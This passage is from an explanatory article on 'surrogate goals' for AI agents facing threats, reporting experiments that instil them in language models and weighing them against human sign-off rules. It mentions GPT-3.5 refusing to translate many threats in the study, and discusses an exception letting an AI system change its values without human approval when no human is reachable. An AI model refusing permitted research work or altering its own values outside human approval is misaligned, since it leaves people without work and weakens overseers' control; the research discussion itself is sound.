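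A surrogate goal could also make an agent waste effort protecting money from fire when nobody is making a threat. The researchers tested for this in 1,216 other scenarios. The three-step method changed the models' behaviour by 1 to 5 per cent, depending on the model, compared with about 9 per cent for fine-tuning. The simple prompt changed it by a little over 5 per cent when the models reasoned before answering, and by more than 10 per cent when they didn't. Oesterheld and colleagues favour the three-step method overall, although GPT-3.5 refused to translate so many threats that it gave usable answers in only 55 of the 101 scenarios.

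These results show that fairly simple methods can give a model the right responses. The models could only give in or refuse, whereas a real partner could make a counteroffer or look for another supplier. The experiments also had no opponent choosing which threat to make, so they don't show whether a threatener would believe the surrogate goal was real. Current models are far more capable than the ones fine-tuned for these experiments in April 2024, so the methods may now work better.

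### Surrogate goals alongside sign-off

Surrogate goals can't replace sign-off because the firm's partners, not the firm, have to adopt them. A sign-off requirement restrains the firm's agent, while a surrogate goal protects a partner when that agent carries out a threat. The firm can't count on its partners to have surrogate goals, and the threats its agent carries out will hurt those that don't.

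The two methods can work together, but only if the firm's reviewer treats both threats alike. Burning the firm's own money doesn't harm the partner, so it isn't coercive under the earlier definition, and the firm could let its agent do it without approval. That would make the surrogate threat more credible than the original. With the reluctant reviewer, the partner refuses the original demand and expects to lose 4.5. If the firm's agent could burn money without asking the reviewer, the partner's agent would give in and the partner would lose 5. If the reviewer also had to approve the burning, and did so as often as she approved suspensions, the partner's agent would still refuse and the partner would lose nothing.

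A rule requiring human approval can also stop an AI system from adopting a surrogate goal. DiGiovanni imagines developers who forbid a system to change its values without human approval. If nobody could be reached, perhaps because a war had killed everyone, the system could never adopt a surrogate goal. He suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the system can't check with a human. The partner's owner has a simpler solution. She can approve the surrogate goal when she first deploys the agent, before anyone has threatened it.
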